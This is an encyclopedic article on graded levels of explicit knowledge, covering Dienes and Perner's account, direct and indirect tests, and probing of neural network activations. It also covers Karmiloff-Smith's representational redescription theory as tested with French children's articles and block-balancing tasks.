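# Graded levels of explicit knowledge in developmental and cognitive psychology

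## What it means for knowledge to be implicit or explicit

In psychology, implicit knowledge shapes a person's behaviour even though some or all of what the person knows has no representation in their mind. Knowledge is explicit when at least some aspect of it is represented. English articles are an everyday example. A fluent speaker says "I saw a dog in the garden" and then "the dog ran off", and notices at once if somebody else swaps "a" and "the". Asked for the reason, the speaker often answers that it just sounds right. A linguist can write down a rule that fits the speaker's sentences (roughly, "the" goes with things the listener can already identify), but this doesn't show whether the speaker's mind represents all or part of that rule.

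Researchers on memory, learning, perception and child development have used "implicit" and "explicit" mostly as opposites, and not always with the same meaning. Some psychologists have argued instead that knowledge becomes explicit by degrees. Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, proposed that children recode knowledge they already have through a series of levels, and can put it into words only at the last level. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, asked which parts of a piece of knowledge a person represents: its content, the attitude of knowing it, or the self who knows.

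### What a representation is, and what it leaves out

A representation is a physical thing that is about something else. Dienes and Perner, in *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, give the example of a town map, which is paper and ink but is about the town. They then explain how a pattern of firing neurons could be about cats. Following the philosopher Fred Dretske, they argue that the pattern represents cats because its function is to indicate them. It has that function because evolution or learning has preserved it for its role in the person's dealings with cats. If a skunk sets off the pattern on a dark night, the pattern misrepresents the skunk. Correlation alone can't explain this mistake, because if the pattern represented whatever it occurred with, it would have correctly detected "a cat or a skunk on a dark night".

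An aspect of what someone knows is explicit when some internal state has the function of indicating that aspect. This requires at least two possible states, one for "cat" and another for "not a cat" or "can't tell". For example, a device might enter one state when a cat is in front of its sensors and a different state for a dog. The full content of the cat state is "this is a cat", but the state doesn't vary with which cat is there, so the device represents the kind of animal explicitly and the individual only implicitly. Dienes and Perner give the same account of the dance by which a honeybee directs other bees to nectar. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so direction is explicit, but that the dance is about nectar remains implicit because nothing in the dance varies to indicate it.

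In this usage, an unrepresented aspect is implicit only if it has to hold for the explicit part to mean what it means. Similarly, in ordinary speech, someone who sincerely asserts that the present king of France is bald conveys that France has a king without saying so.

Calling knowledge explicit is therefore not very informative unless we specify which aspect is explicit. The English speaker may well have a mental state that distinguishes "my listener can pick this out" from "my listener can't", but no state for the rule that links this difference to a choice of word. Explicit knowledge also need not be conscious. The animal detector makes the kind of animal explicit, but nobody supposes that it is aware of anything.

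### Information in a system and information the system can use

One thing carries information about another when learning the state of the first reduces uncertainty about the second, as smoke does for fire. Information theory measures the reduction as

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X), the entropy of X, is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. If a fire is exactly as likely as not, the uncertainty about it is one bit. If smoke appears when there is a fire and never otherwise, seeing whether there is smoke leaves no uncertainty, and smoke carries one bit about fire.

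A state can easily carry information, though. The measure is symmetrical, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a printed map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink in stock at the factory that printed it. A visitor finding her way uses only the information about the streets. Yetman counts information as exploitable by a system when the system's behaviour can depend on the information-bearing state in a way that fits its content. Someone who can use the map only to mop up spilled milk has information about the streets but cannot exploit it.

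Accessibility concerns which processes in a system can use a piece of information, and for what. It is rarely all or none. Dienes and Perner compare two ways of building the fact that all humans are mortal into a computer program. A programmer can store it as a general statement, which the program's rules of inference consult when needed, or write a procedure that adds "mortal" to the record of every human who enters the database. Both programs reach the same conclusions about each new person. But only the program with the stored statement can treat the rule as a hypothesis or check it against other evidence, because the procedure has no state that separates considering the rule from applying it. The procedure is quick, however, since it doesn't need to search a large store. Human vision shows a similar difference in access. In experiments that Dienes and Perner cite, people used unconscious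 visual information when they moved to touch an object, but when they pointed at it they used conscious information that visual illusions could distort.

Dienes and Perner reject the simpler definition of "implicit" as "inaccessible". They argue persuasively that knowledge no process could use would leave no trace in behaviour, so nobody would have grounds for positing it. A description of knowledge as inaccessible therefore needs to specify to what process and for what purpose.

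### Why two categories seemed too few

Researchers have variously counted knowledge as explicit when a person can report it in words, is conscious of it, can control its use at will, or can apply it flexibly to a new problem. If these abilities always appeared together, a single division between implicit and explicit knowledge would be enough, and it would hardly matter which ability researchers used to draw it.

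Conscious access, verbal report, control and flexible use often occur separately. Most people can picture the way through a familiar building but would describe it poorly, and Karmiloff-Smith accordingly did not limit conscious access to what can be put into words. Dienes and Perner point to a 1995 experiment in which people had some control, though limited, over knowledge they were not aware of. Karmiloff-Smith also argued that children begin to use their knowledge flexibly, relating and reorganising its parts, well before they are conscious of doing so. A scheme with only two categories, implicit and explicit, has to group a child at that point with either the child who merely runs a fixed routine or the child who can explain the rule.

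Karmiloff-Smith also objected to the word "implicit", writing that to say a child has some knowledge implicitly is "merely to name the problem". The word does not specify the form in which the child stores the knowledge or what can access it. Observers also risk crediting the child with their own analysis. An adult who hears a child use one word correctly in two ways sees the connection between the uses, but the child may have learned them as two unrelated routines.

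None of this settles how many levels there are. Karmiloff-Smith was confident that two categories were too few, but she described her own upper levels as speculation. Anyone who proposes more levels also has to explain what increases from one to the next. Dienes and Perner argued that if "explicit" simply means "conscious", it is a mystery why an unconscious level should count as more explicit than the one below it. In their account, a piece of knowledge becomes more explicit as the person represents more aspects of it.

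### Direct and indirect tests

Experimenters looking for knowledge that people cannot report usually compare direct and indirect tests. In a direct test, they ask people about a fact, while in an indirect test, they give people a different task and check whether the fact influences their performance.

Indirect and direct tests of memory can use the same kind of material and differ only in their instructions. In *Caffeine Enhances Memory Performance in Young Adults*, participants first rated a list of words for pleasantness. They then saw word stems, which are the openings of words, such as BAS, and completed each with the first word that came to mind. This tests memory for the list indirectly, because the instruction does not mention the list. Afterwards they saw more stems and had to complete them with words from the rating task, which tests memory directly.

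People with amnesia can fail a test of explicit memory but pass a test of implicit memory. *Repetition Priming in Individuals with Amnestic Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer's Dementia* traces this finding to Warrington and Weiskrantz, whose amnesic patients did not consciously remember words they had just studied. When asked for the first word that came to mind, the same patients completed word stems with studied words more often than with unstudied ones. Levy, Stark and Squire later found the same effect using word meanings instead of spellings, as *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* summarises. Participants answered questions such as whether quince is a type of fruit about 160 milliseconds faster when they had recently studied the word. The advantage was as large in amnesic patients as in healthy people of similar age and education, even though some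 of the patients performed at chance at recognising studied words after the same five-minute delay.

The terms "direct" and "indirect" describe tests, not kinds of knowledge. A participant who remembers nothing may still guess correctly on a direct test because the right word comes to mind easily, and one who remembers the list well may use that memory on an indirect test. The two tests can also give different results when they are equally insensitive. A short direct test can miss a weak ability, and an indirect effect can be statistically reliable while providing very little information about any single trial. This is a problem for the many experiments on unconscious perception that reported chance performance on a direct test and a reliable effect on an indirect measure, and concluded that participants processed the stimulus unconsciously.

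Streicher, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, put direct and indirect measures on a common scale of sensitivity. They reanalysed 80 experimental conditions from 16 brain-imaging studies and found that the indirect measure, brain activity, was more sensitive in only eight. They resolved doubtful choices in favour of finding such an advantage, which makes the low count stronger evidence, but they had to estimate most of the indirect sensitivities from published summary figures and took a key parameter from a single dataset. The result undermines a method of inference and many conclusions that rested on it, but it does not show that unconscious perception never happens. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* also compares the two measures directly, with about 500 trials per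 participant at each time interval. A preceding stimulus influenced responses in much the same way in every participant, although their ability to identify that stimulus ranged from chance to well above it. The amnesia findings are also stronger evidence than failure on a direct test alone, because the patients showed as much priming as healthy people.

### Reading and changing the states of an artificial network

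Behaviour is limited evidence of what a person knows, even when the statistics are sound. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who has to get to her children's school from a new starting point to collect them. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or kept turning right out of habit, and in all three cases she arrives. To tell these apart, we would need to look at what went on in her mind.

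Artificial neural networks make that possible to an unusual degree. They consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a simple function of the total. Training sets the weights, which ordinarily then stay the same from one input to the next. The activations, which are the numbers the units produce, change with the input, and researchers can record all of them.

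A linear probe is a tool for finding out what a set of activations carries information about. Yetman's illustration is a network that translates between English and French. A researcher feeds it many sentences, records the activations h₁, h₂, … hₙ of its first hidden layer each time, and labels each record with the language of the sentence. The probe computes a weighted sum,

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

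and predicts French if the score is above zero and English if it is below. The numbers w and b belong to the probe. The researcher adjusts them until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can, then tries the probe on sentences that played no part in the fitting. Success there shows that the language of the input is decodable from that layer by a decoder of this kind.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, connects this to the measure of information given above. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, cannot be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once the activations are known. The activations must therefore carry at least as much information about the property as the original uncertainty minus the probe's error. If half the sentences are English and half are French, the original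 uncertainty is one bit, so an average error of 0.2 bits would mean that the layer carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the language.

A successful probe shows what an outside observer can recover from a network. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt, where I may not be able to follow the clues even if someone cleverer can. Researchers therefore prefer small, simple probes that compute only a weighted sum, reasoning that a large network could compute one too. But this shows only that the network could use the information, and a layer may carry a good deal of information that later layers never use. A failed probe shows even less, because the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect.

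Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. Yetman describes work by Nanda and colleagues on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. They trained a linear probe to recover from the activations whether each square held one of the current player's pieces, one of the opponent's, or none. They then altered the activations to change a single square from the opponent's to the current player's, and the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The encoded board state therefore plays a part in predicting moves, but this experiment does not test whether any other process could use it.

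Interventions can also mislead. One set of activations may carry information about several properties, so a change aimed at one property can disturb another. Harding therefore requires an intervention to leave everything else unchanged. If the output does not change, the state may still have contributed to it, because a second pathway may be enough to produce the same result.

Anyone who claims that a piece of knowledge is explicit to some degree, in a child or in a network, must therefore say what the state represents and what it leaves implicit, and which processes can use it and for what. They also need evidence for these answers, not just evidence that an observer can find the regularity. Hearing a speaker correctly say "a dog" and then "the dog" does not provide any of this information.

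## French children's use of articles: the theory of representational redescription

Karmiloff-Smith looked for such evidence in French-speaking children who already used articles correctly. Her 1986 study covers determiners, words such as *un* (a), *le* and *la* (the) and *mon* (my) that come before a noun, and adjectives that help a listener pick out an object. She compared how children corrected themselves mid-speech with how they explained their wording when an experimenter asked about it. Children were already making subtle corrections to their articles at an age when hardly any of their explanations mentioned an article. To explain this gap, she proposed representational redescription, a process that recodes knowledge already in the mind into formats that more of the mind can use. In *Précis of Beyond modularity* (1994), she described it as the process by which information in a cognitive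 system becomes "explicit knowledge to that system".

### Repairs and explanations

Most of the material comes from experiments with children aged 4 to 12 that Karmiloff-Smith ran for a 1979 book. In one game, a boy doll and a girl doll each had a playroom, and the rooms differed in how many of each toy they held. The experimenter asked one doll to lend "the ball" or "a ball", and the child had to work out which doll the experimenter was talking to. "The ball" fits a doll with one ball, and "a ball" fits a doll with several. In another task, the child heard a short story in which a boy took "the apple". The child then said how many apples there were.

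Other tasks tested the children's own speech. In one, the child and an experimenter each had a parking lot of toy cars and lorries. A second experimenter put some of the vehicles in a garage while the first one's eyes were closed, and the child then had to explain which vehicles to move. Both lots had red cars, so "my red cars" and "the red cars" meant different things. Only the child's lot had yellow cars, so the listener would move the right ones whether the child said "my yellow cars" or "the yellow cars".

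In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of Karmiloff-Smith's selected papers, Thomas and Johnson write that children start using articles correctly between the ages of 4 and 5. The 1986 paper counts 482 spontaneous repairs, some from a later study of storytelling, and 514 explanations, but it doesn't report rates of correct use or the number of children.

Some repairs corrected a mistake. A four-year-old said "the rabbit" and changed it to "a rabbit", because another rabbit was already in the box. A few added an unnecessary description, such as "the tiny little church" when there was only one church. Karmiloff-Smith was most interested in repairs to phrases that contained no mistake. A six-year-old with only one cup in view said "you hid a cup" and changed it to "the cup". Another began to say *le canard rose* (the pink duck) and started again with *le canard*, although the duck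 was pink and was the only duck there. She proposes that the child dropped "pink" to avoid suggesting that there were ducks of other colours. To do this, a child must take account of the phrase they might have used instead.

The explanations all came from children who had done the task correctly, but many did not refer to the experimenter's wording. In the playroom game, one four-year-old said the experimenter was talking to the boy doll because boys like to play with cars. A seven-year-old pointed out that the boy doll had three balls and the girl doll only one. Another seven-year-old mentioned the article, explaining that the experimenter had said "a pen". An eight-year-old also gave the phrase the experimenter would have used to the other doll.

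| Age | Repairs | Share that corrected no error | Explanations | Share that mentioned only the word used | Share that related it to other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54 | 13% | 22 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 75 | 28% | 58 | 4% | 0% |
| 6 | 71 | 58% | 51 | 22% | 3% |
| 7 | 83 | 84% | 97 | 35% | 5% |
| 8 | 73 | 82% | 108 | 25% | 15% |
| 9 | 62 | 97% | 105 | 36% | 48% |
| 10 | 37 | 100% | 37 | 54% | 37% |
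| 11–12 | 27 | 92% | 36 | 19% | 77% |

*The "no error" column leaves out repairs that only added an unneeded description.*

These percentages describe the mix of repairs and explanations at each age, not how often children produced them, and one talkative child may have contributed many responses. Experimenters did not ask the four-year-olds for explanations in every task, and Karmiloff-Smith warned that a child who gives no explanation may still have the knowledge. Even so, the four- and five-year-olds made about 28 repairs that corrected no error, while none of their 80 explanations related one word to another. It seems fairly safe to conclude that, for the group as a whole, these repairs come before explanations of the same contrast. The figures can't show that correct use comes before the repairs, because the youngest children already made them. Karmiloff-Smith relied on her earlier results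 for that claim.

Some of the repairs also have a simpler possible explanation. A single cup that someone has just hidden fits both "a cup" and "the cup", so two separate routines might start together and the slower one might then take over from the other. The child would then make the repair without needing to link the two articles mentally. This explains less naturally why one child took back the word "pink", which was true and had done no harm.

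### "Un mouchoir" and "un de mouchoir"

French uses the same word, *un*, for "a" and "one", so *un mouchoir* can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief", as opposed to two. Children first use *un mouchoir* correctly for both. Later, some of them keep *un mouchoir* for "a handkerchief" but say *un de mouchoir* when they mean "one handkerchief". Adults do not use the phrase this way. Later still, the children drop the extra *de* and go back to *un mouchoir* for both meanings.

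Karmiloff-Smith proposed that children use *un* correctly at first because they have learned a separate routine for each meaning, and both routines happen to produce *un*. The child does not yet represent the fact that the two routines produce the same word. When the child's mind later recodes the routines, it can compare them, and it then has to keep track of the shared word. Adding *de* keeps the two meanings apart while the child gets used to this, much as counting on fingers helps with arithmetic. The child stops needing *de* once the links between the word and its two meanings are stable.

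The final *un mouchoir* therefore sounds just like the first, but Karmiloff-Smith held that different representations produce the two. An experimenter who recorded only correct answers would miss the change in representation.

The error is good evidence that something changed after the child had succeeded, but weaker evidence of what changed. In the 1986 paper, Karmiloff-Smith presented it as an example and did not count how often it occurred. Children may also have picked up the *de* from ordinary speech. One six-year-old in the study says "y en a pas deux de chaussures" (there aren't two shoes), which is normal spoken French and has *de* after a number. This would explain where the children got the form, but not why they began to need it after managing without it.

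### The four levels

Karmiloff-Smith described four formats in which a mind can hold the same knowledge. She labelled them I, E-i, E-ii and E-iii in 1986, and later I, E1, E2 and E3.

At Level I, knowledge is a procedure in whatever code the child learned it in, which may be linguistic, spatial, temporal or kinaesthetic (bodily movement). The child can run the procedure from start to finish, but no other process can access its parts. A child with Level I knowledge of *un* can ask for a handkerchief and can count one handkerchief, but has no representation of what the two procedures share. Recoding has not yet begun, so the procedure keeps all its detail.

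E1 is a copy of the procedure in the same code, with its parts now separately available. Unconscious processes can scan these parts and link them, and can register that one form has two functions or that two forms have related functions. Karmiloff-Smith called these processes "metaprocedural" because they work on the child's own procedures and not on the outside world. The copy leaves out some detail, such as particular constraints on how the child pronounces a form, but makes the form's meaning and function easier to access. Karmiloff-Smith compared this to an early computer program for solving picture analogies, which described a picture first as points, then as lines, then as shapes. The description in shapes was useful for comparing pictures but contained no information about the points. The child keeps the original Level I procedure and can still run it.

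At E1, a relation between uses of a word becomes explicit, and this may happen for one relation at a time. A child might link the various uses of *un* while the relation between *un* and *le* is still implicit. Until that relation is explicit too, the child can use both articles correctly but does not treat them as a contrast. Adults do treat articles as contrasting, so "a dog" is informative to them partly because the speaker did not say "the dog".

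E2 comes from a second recoding, still in the original code, and makes the knowledge available to consciousness, though not necessarily in words. Karmiloff-Smith held that every recoding loses detail but makes knowledge more accessible. She did not specify what detail this one loses.

At E3 the knowledge moves into a common, abstract code, which she called a form of "mentalese". This code lacks the spatial, temporal and causal constraints of the earlier ones, so it is easier to put into language. It also lets the mind link knowledge it had held in separate codes. Before E3, a person may know the same thing in a spatial and a linguistic form without representing the two as the same.

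However, a child who can state a rule has not necessarily reached E3. Karmiloff-Smith cites Hennessy's work on children who could repeat a teacher's arithmetic principles perfectly but broke them in their own calculations. They had learned the words directly, without recoding their own procedures, so the principles had no effect on how they calculated. In Karmiloff-Smith's theory, a procedure can reach E2 or E3 only through E1.

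The level a person draws on may also depend on the task. In one study, five-year-olds who were asked to repeat the last sentence of a story could repeat the whole sentence, not just its final clause. Yet in another study, some children over ten did not consistently accept that "the" is a word. Karmiloff-Smith suggested that knowledge a child needs only as a means to some other goal can stay at Level I or E1. A direct question makes that knowledge the goal, which requires Level E2 or E3.

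### The three phases

The levels are formats of knowledge, while the phases are periods in the learning of a particular form, such as *un*. In phase 1, the child tries to match adult speech. Feedback about matches and mismatches builds up a store of separate procedures, and new ones do not have to be consistent with old ones. The phase ends when the child reliably uses the form correctly.

In phase 2 the child pays less attention to adult speech and unconsciously works on these stored procedures, recoding them from Level I to E1 and linking forms with functions. Karmiloff-Smith thought this work sometimes overloads the child, producing new errors such as *un de mouchoir* and repairs to phrases that were already good enough. In phase 3 the child brings the new links back into line with adult speech, and the extra markings and repairs disappear.

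Speech in phase 3 still draws on E1 representations, so phase 3 does not correspond to E3. Recoding into E2 and E3 becomes possible only after the cycle is complete, when the mind may also store a group of linked forms as one system. Karmiloff-Smith thought this happens to determiners because a speaker's choice of one depends on the ones they have already used. She did not expect it for verbs such as "give" and "put", which overlap in meaning but do not organise a conversation in this way.

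The phases describe a child's progress with a particular piece of knowledge, not stages of childhood. A child can be in phase 1 for one word, in phase 2 for another and past all the phases for a third in the same week. If we say that a six-year-old "is at E1", we therefore need to specify which piece of knowledge we mean.

### Why success should lead to change

Jean Piaget, in whose Geneva laboratory Karmiloff-Smith trained, held that conflict and contradiction drive cognitive development. When a child's way of understanding something fails, the child reorganises it to restore a balance. Karmiloff-Smith agreed that failure helps children build procedures in phase 1, but she argued that the move to phase 2 begins when a procedure has worked repeatedly and the child's internal state is stable. Conflict between procedures matters only after this, because until then the child stores them separately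 and does not notice that they conflict.

She also argued against a more recent model by John Marshall and John Morton, in which awareness of language comes from a mechanism that detects errors. If this also explained development, she replied, children would never become aware of any part of language they had learned without trouble. It would also be hard to explain why awareness takes years to appear, since the mechanism would have been available all along.

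The French data support part of this. Children stopped saying *un mouchoir* even though everyone understood it, which suggests that they did not need a failure of communication before reorganising their knowledge. But the fact that the change followed success does not show that success caused it. The children might still have been noticing small mismatches in less common uses of *un*, or might have heard more French by then. Karmiloff-Smith wrote of a "stability criterion" that starts the next phase, but did not specify how much success is enough or how the mind measures it.

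Karmiloff-Smith concluded from the gap in the data that conscious awareness has little or no role in learning a language. A study by Böhme that she discusses suggests otherwise. German-speaking children who showed more awareness of possessives and gender marking in a first test performed better five months later, whereas good performance in the first test predicted neither later performance nor later awareness. Karmiloff-Smith answered that the experimenters had prompted the awareness by asking children to find, correct and explain errors, which might help in some cases without being part of how children normally learn. Her reply is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that awareness can sometimes guide learning as well as result from it.

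### The revision of 1992

The French data did not separate the two levels above E1, because Karmiloff-Smith's evidence for conscious access was what the children said. A child who consciously knew why *le* was right but couldn't put it into words would have looked the same as a child with no conscious knowledge of it.

In her 1992 book, *Beyond Modularity*, she therefore merged the top two levels for most purposes and wrote them as E2/3. She lacked the evidence to separate them, because researchers had studied conscious access almost entirely through verbal report. To find knowledge that is conscious but not verbal, an experimenter would need a sign of awareness other than speech, such as a drawing or a deliberate demonstration, and a way to distinguish that sign from skilled behaviour. Dienes and Perner later tried to match her levels to the categories of their own account.

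### A mechanism, or a name for the change?

Karmiloff-Smith complained that the word "implicit" only names a problem, and critics could say the same of "redescription". She described the input (a procedure that works) and the output (a copy with usable parts), but not the steps in between. Suppose a child has one routine that produces *un* when counting and another that produces it when asking for a handkerchief, no matter which one. Some process has to divide each routine into a form and a function before the two can be compared, and the theory has no rule for dividing them.

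*Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets* describes early readers who were inclined to believe the theory but wanted more than the evidence from children. Thomas and Johnson quote the philosopher Aaron Sloman, who admired Karmiloff-Smith's 1992 book and thought that robots would need something like redescription to reflect on what they had done. He observed, however, that the book "does not provide mechanisms", though she clearly knew that somebody had to. Thomas and Johnson add that in 1986 she borrowed terms such as "procedures", "scanning" and "recoding" from the computer programs of the time. These terms make her account sound like a program, but it could not have been run as one.

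Carassa and Tirassa raised a different objection in their commentary on the 1992 book, arguing that the model concerns how a mind uses knowledge, not how it represents it. On this view, a child who begins to repair *un* may have the same knowledge of *un* as before but use it in more ways. The objection has some force because, in Karmiloff-Smith's own remarks about means and goals, the purpose of the task determines which level the child uses.

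The two descriptions may both be true. In Dienes and Perner's example of the two computer programs, a difference in format explained the difference in use. But to show that children's knowledge changes format, we would need an effect that wider use alone does not predict. The theory's best candidate is the loss of detail. If E1 is a simplified copy, a child relying on it should sometimes do worse on the details the copy leaves out, and should do well again when a task uses the old procedure. The study of determiners did not test this. Karmiloff-Smith's work on balancing blocks comes closer, because older children failed at something younger children could do by feel.

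Fiona Spensley proposed a rival model that is recursive, meaning that a process takes its own output as its next input. One operation could then in principle make knowledge more and more flexible, with no need to decide between three levels and four. This simplification is attractive because so little evidence separated the top levels, but researchers would still need to explain how the operation works.

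Part of the trouble is that the theory can accommodate so much. In a pilot study, Karmiloff-Smith found that older children and adults could not explain why they chose a pronoun over a full noun phrase at a given point in conversation. This seems to conflict with the theory's claim that successful knowledge moves towards consciousness. She suggested that such choices, after recoding, become inaccessible to consciousness again because speech is too fast to allow reflection. She also allowed that much recoding leaves no visible sign. Each suggestion is plausible, but together they make it hard to name a piece of adult knowledge that would count against the theory.

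The theory does make risky claims about order. Karmiloff-Smith accepted that finding five-year-olds who could explain how determiners form a system would refute several of her hypotheses. She also predicted that certain children with hydrocephalus, who spoke fluently despite very low IQs, would not make the repairs she had found, because their speech would rest on procedures that had not been recoded. Redescription is therefore more than a label for "getting better at language". The theory seems to constrain when a change starts, what it makes possible and in what order, but still to lack a mechanism for it.

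Karmiloff-Smith did not really dispute this. In her 1994 response to the commentators, which Thomas and Johnson quote, she had hoped for solutions from their own fields and was disappointed that many were "simply pointing to the under-specification of my framework", which she had already admitted. Karmiloff-Smith (1997), in *Promissory notes, genetic clocks, and epigenetic outcomes*, answered two further commentaries on redescription, attributing some objections to misunderstanding and discussing shortcomings of her own. Brook, in *Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription*, tried to build the missing part with an artificial neural network, although McClelland, in *Representational redescription*, recalls that Karmiloff-Smith doubted such networks captured anything beyond implicit learning.

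According to Thomas and Johnson, Karmiloff-Smith eventually gave up the detailed model, with its phases and levels, and became more interested in computational models consistent with how the brain works. For years she wrote little about redescription. Near the end of her career she returned to the general idea and connected it with Stanislas Dehaene's proposal of a global workspace, in which information from specialised brain systems becomes available to many others and to consciousness. This could explain how knowledge reaches more of the mind, but it does not explain how a child's routine for saying *un* separates into parts that the rest of the mind can use.

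## Balancing blocks and drawing impossible people: tests of the redescription levels

Karmiloff-Smith's best-known example of a skill that declines before it recovers comes from a block-balancing task she ran in Geneva with Piaget's collaborator Bärbel Inhelder. She later studied children's drawings to find out how rigid a skill is in its early form. Other psychologists repeated both studies and often saw the behaviour she described, but it doesn't always fit the levels she used to explain it.

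### Blocks on a narrow bar

In *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (1974), Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked children to balance blocks, one at a time, across a metal rod one centimetre wide. Some blocks had evenly spread weight and balanced in the middle. Others had an extra block glued on near one end, so children could see that the middle would not work. A third kind looked even but had metal hidden inside one end. The experimenters saw 44 children aged about four and a half to nine and a half, and saw 23 of them again roughly a year later. The paper's total of 67 children seems to count those 23 twice. The experimenters chose the blocks as they went, to test their guesses about what idea each child was following.

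Children of 4 and 5 balanced the blocks by feel, moving each one over the bar, letting go and catching it until it stayed up. Children of 6 and 7 put the middle of every block on the bar, and when a block with hidden weight fell off, they put it back in the same place. Children of 8 and 9 could balance blocks with or without hidden weight, and Thomas and Johnson report that some explained that a block is sometimes heavier on one side.

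Spensley (1995), in *Representational redescription and the development of cognitive flexibility*, adds details from Karmiloff-Smith's later account of the experiment. The children who insisted on balancing every block at its middle called the other blocks impossible to balance. They kept trying the middle even when the experimenter left an identical block balanced on the bar in front of them. But with their eyes shut, they went back to balancing by feel and succeeded.

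Karmiloff-Smith came to treat these patterns as evidence for her levels. Balancing by feel is a Level I procedure, which works for each block separately. The rule about the middle belongs to E1, where the child has unconsciously picked out a feature common to many successful attempts and now applies it too widely. Flexible success with an explanation belongs to E2/3. The children's success with their eyes shut fits her claim that the original procedure survives after the mind copies it.

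The 1974 paper describes a less tidy pattern. Many children of 4 to 6 began by putting a block down anywhere and pressing on it, then tried it lengthwise, widthwise and on its end before they thought of shifting it along the bar. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder saw similar sequences of actions in children of very different ages. They wrote that the children's explanations of the physical laws developed in neat stages, but that their actions did so less obviously. Spensley points out that neither the original paper nor the later account reports how many children behaved in each way.

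Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder also noticed that the same event could mean different things to different children. A child who only wants the block to stay up sees a fall as a failure and any balanced position as a success. But if a child thinks that things balance in the middle, a block that balances off-centre contradicts that theory, even though it stays up. The children at the middle age were not simply looking for a position that worked, which may explain why they learned so little from the experimenter's balanced block.

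### Turning behaviour into a level

To test the levels, researchers needed rules for assigning children to them. Pine and Messer (2000), in *The effect of explaining another's actions on children's implicit theories of balance*, classified 140 children aged 5 to 9 by their ability to balance beams and their knowledge of why beams balance. The beams in this research have blocks fixed at both ends. Even beams carry the same weight at each end and balance in the middle, while uneven beams are heavier at one end.

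Butler's (2007) doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Utility and Validity of the Representational Redescription Model*, supervised by Karen Pine and David Messer, sets out a version of the criteria that uses three even beams and six uneven ones.

| Level | Uneven beams balanced | First placement | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 4 or more | No preference for the middle | None explicit |
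| Implicit transition | 2 or fewer | No preference for the middle | None explicit |
| Abstraction nonverbal (E1) | 2 or fewer | Middle, for at least 6 of the 9 beams | None explicit |
| Abstraction verbal | 2 or fewer | Middle, for at least 6 of the 9 beams | At least two about weight or the centre |
| Explicit transition | 3 or more | Middle, then adjusted towards the heavier end, for at least 3 uneven beams | At least two about weight or the centre |
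| E3 | 4 or more | Middle, then adjusted towards the heavier end, for at least 3 uneven beams | At least two about weight and two about distance |

*The criteria for the three even beams are left out.*

An explanation such as "It's a bit heavy" counted as explicit, but "I guessed" and "I put one on" did not.

The verbal abstraction level has no obvious place in Karmiloff-Smith's scheme. She reserved knowledge that a child can put into words for E3, but these children talk about weight while still failing to balance the uneven beams. Specifying which aspect of balance is explicit largely resolves this conflict. The children represent weight as relevant and can say so, but they do not yet take into account that a heavy end can sit closer to the bar.

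Another result is hard to reconcile with the lowest level of the scale. Butler reports that Pine and colleagues asked children whether they could balance a particular beam before handing it to them, and that the answers suggested even children at the implicit level had some knowledge they could use to make a prediction. Either these children had a second source of knowledge about beams, or they could use their balancing procedure without carrying it out, which Level I rules out.

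The criteria also guarantee that a graph of success against level will dip in the middle, however children actually develop. A child must balance at least four uneven beams to be placed at the implicit level, and no more than two to be placed at either abstraction level. To find out whether children go through such a dip, researchers have to compare success across ages or, better still, follow the same children over time.

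### Does success fall before it rises?

Krist, Horz and Schönfeld compared age groups in *Children's block balancing revisited* and reported no evidence for redescription. As Butler describes the study, they gave children of 4, 5, 6 and 8 a set of five even and uneven beams, and success improved almost in a straight line with age. They did not record what the children said. Butler replies that the theory links the dip in success to verbal knowledge, not age, so a comparison of age groups would not be expected to show it.

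This reply is partly right. If one child insists on balancing blocks at the middle for a few months at age 5 and another does so at 7, the average for each age can rise smoothly even though both children got worse for a time. But the reply also considerably weakens the original case, because Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder's evidence consisted largely of differences between age groups, and the coding guarantees a dip when performance is plotted against verbal knowledge instead of age.

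Repeated tests of the same children are therefore much more informative. Pine and Messer (2003), in *The development of representations as children learn about balancing*, tested children on five successive days, and according to Butler the children moved through the levels in the expected order. Butler also ran a microgenetic study, in which a researcher tests the same children often enough to catch a change as it happens. Over four sessions, children tended to stay stable for a period before advancing, as Karmiloff-Smith had proposed, and a new kind of explanation could appear before success improved. Some children, however, were at a less advanced level in the last session than in the first. These reversals count against a strictly fixed order, although a few are unsurprising when a single beam can decide a child's level.

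Spensley had found a dip between age groups when she repeated the block task with 30 children aged 4 to 8. She used hollow cardboard blocks, some with hidden weights.

| Age | Even weight | Slight hidden weight | Visible weight | Strong hidden weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
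| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of children who balanced each of the small blocks.*

The five-year-olds did worst, and some of them clearly insisted on the middle. But Spensley tested only four to eight children at each age, and the three who gave up were all five-year-olds. The four-year-olds also had a bar more than twice as wide as everyone else's. She called the experiment flawed and advised caution about the numbers, which seems right.

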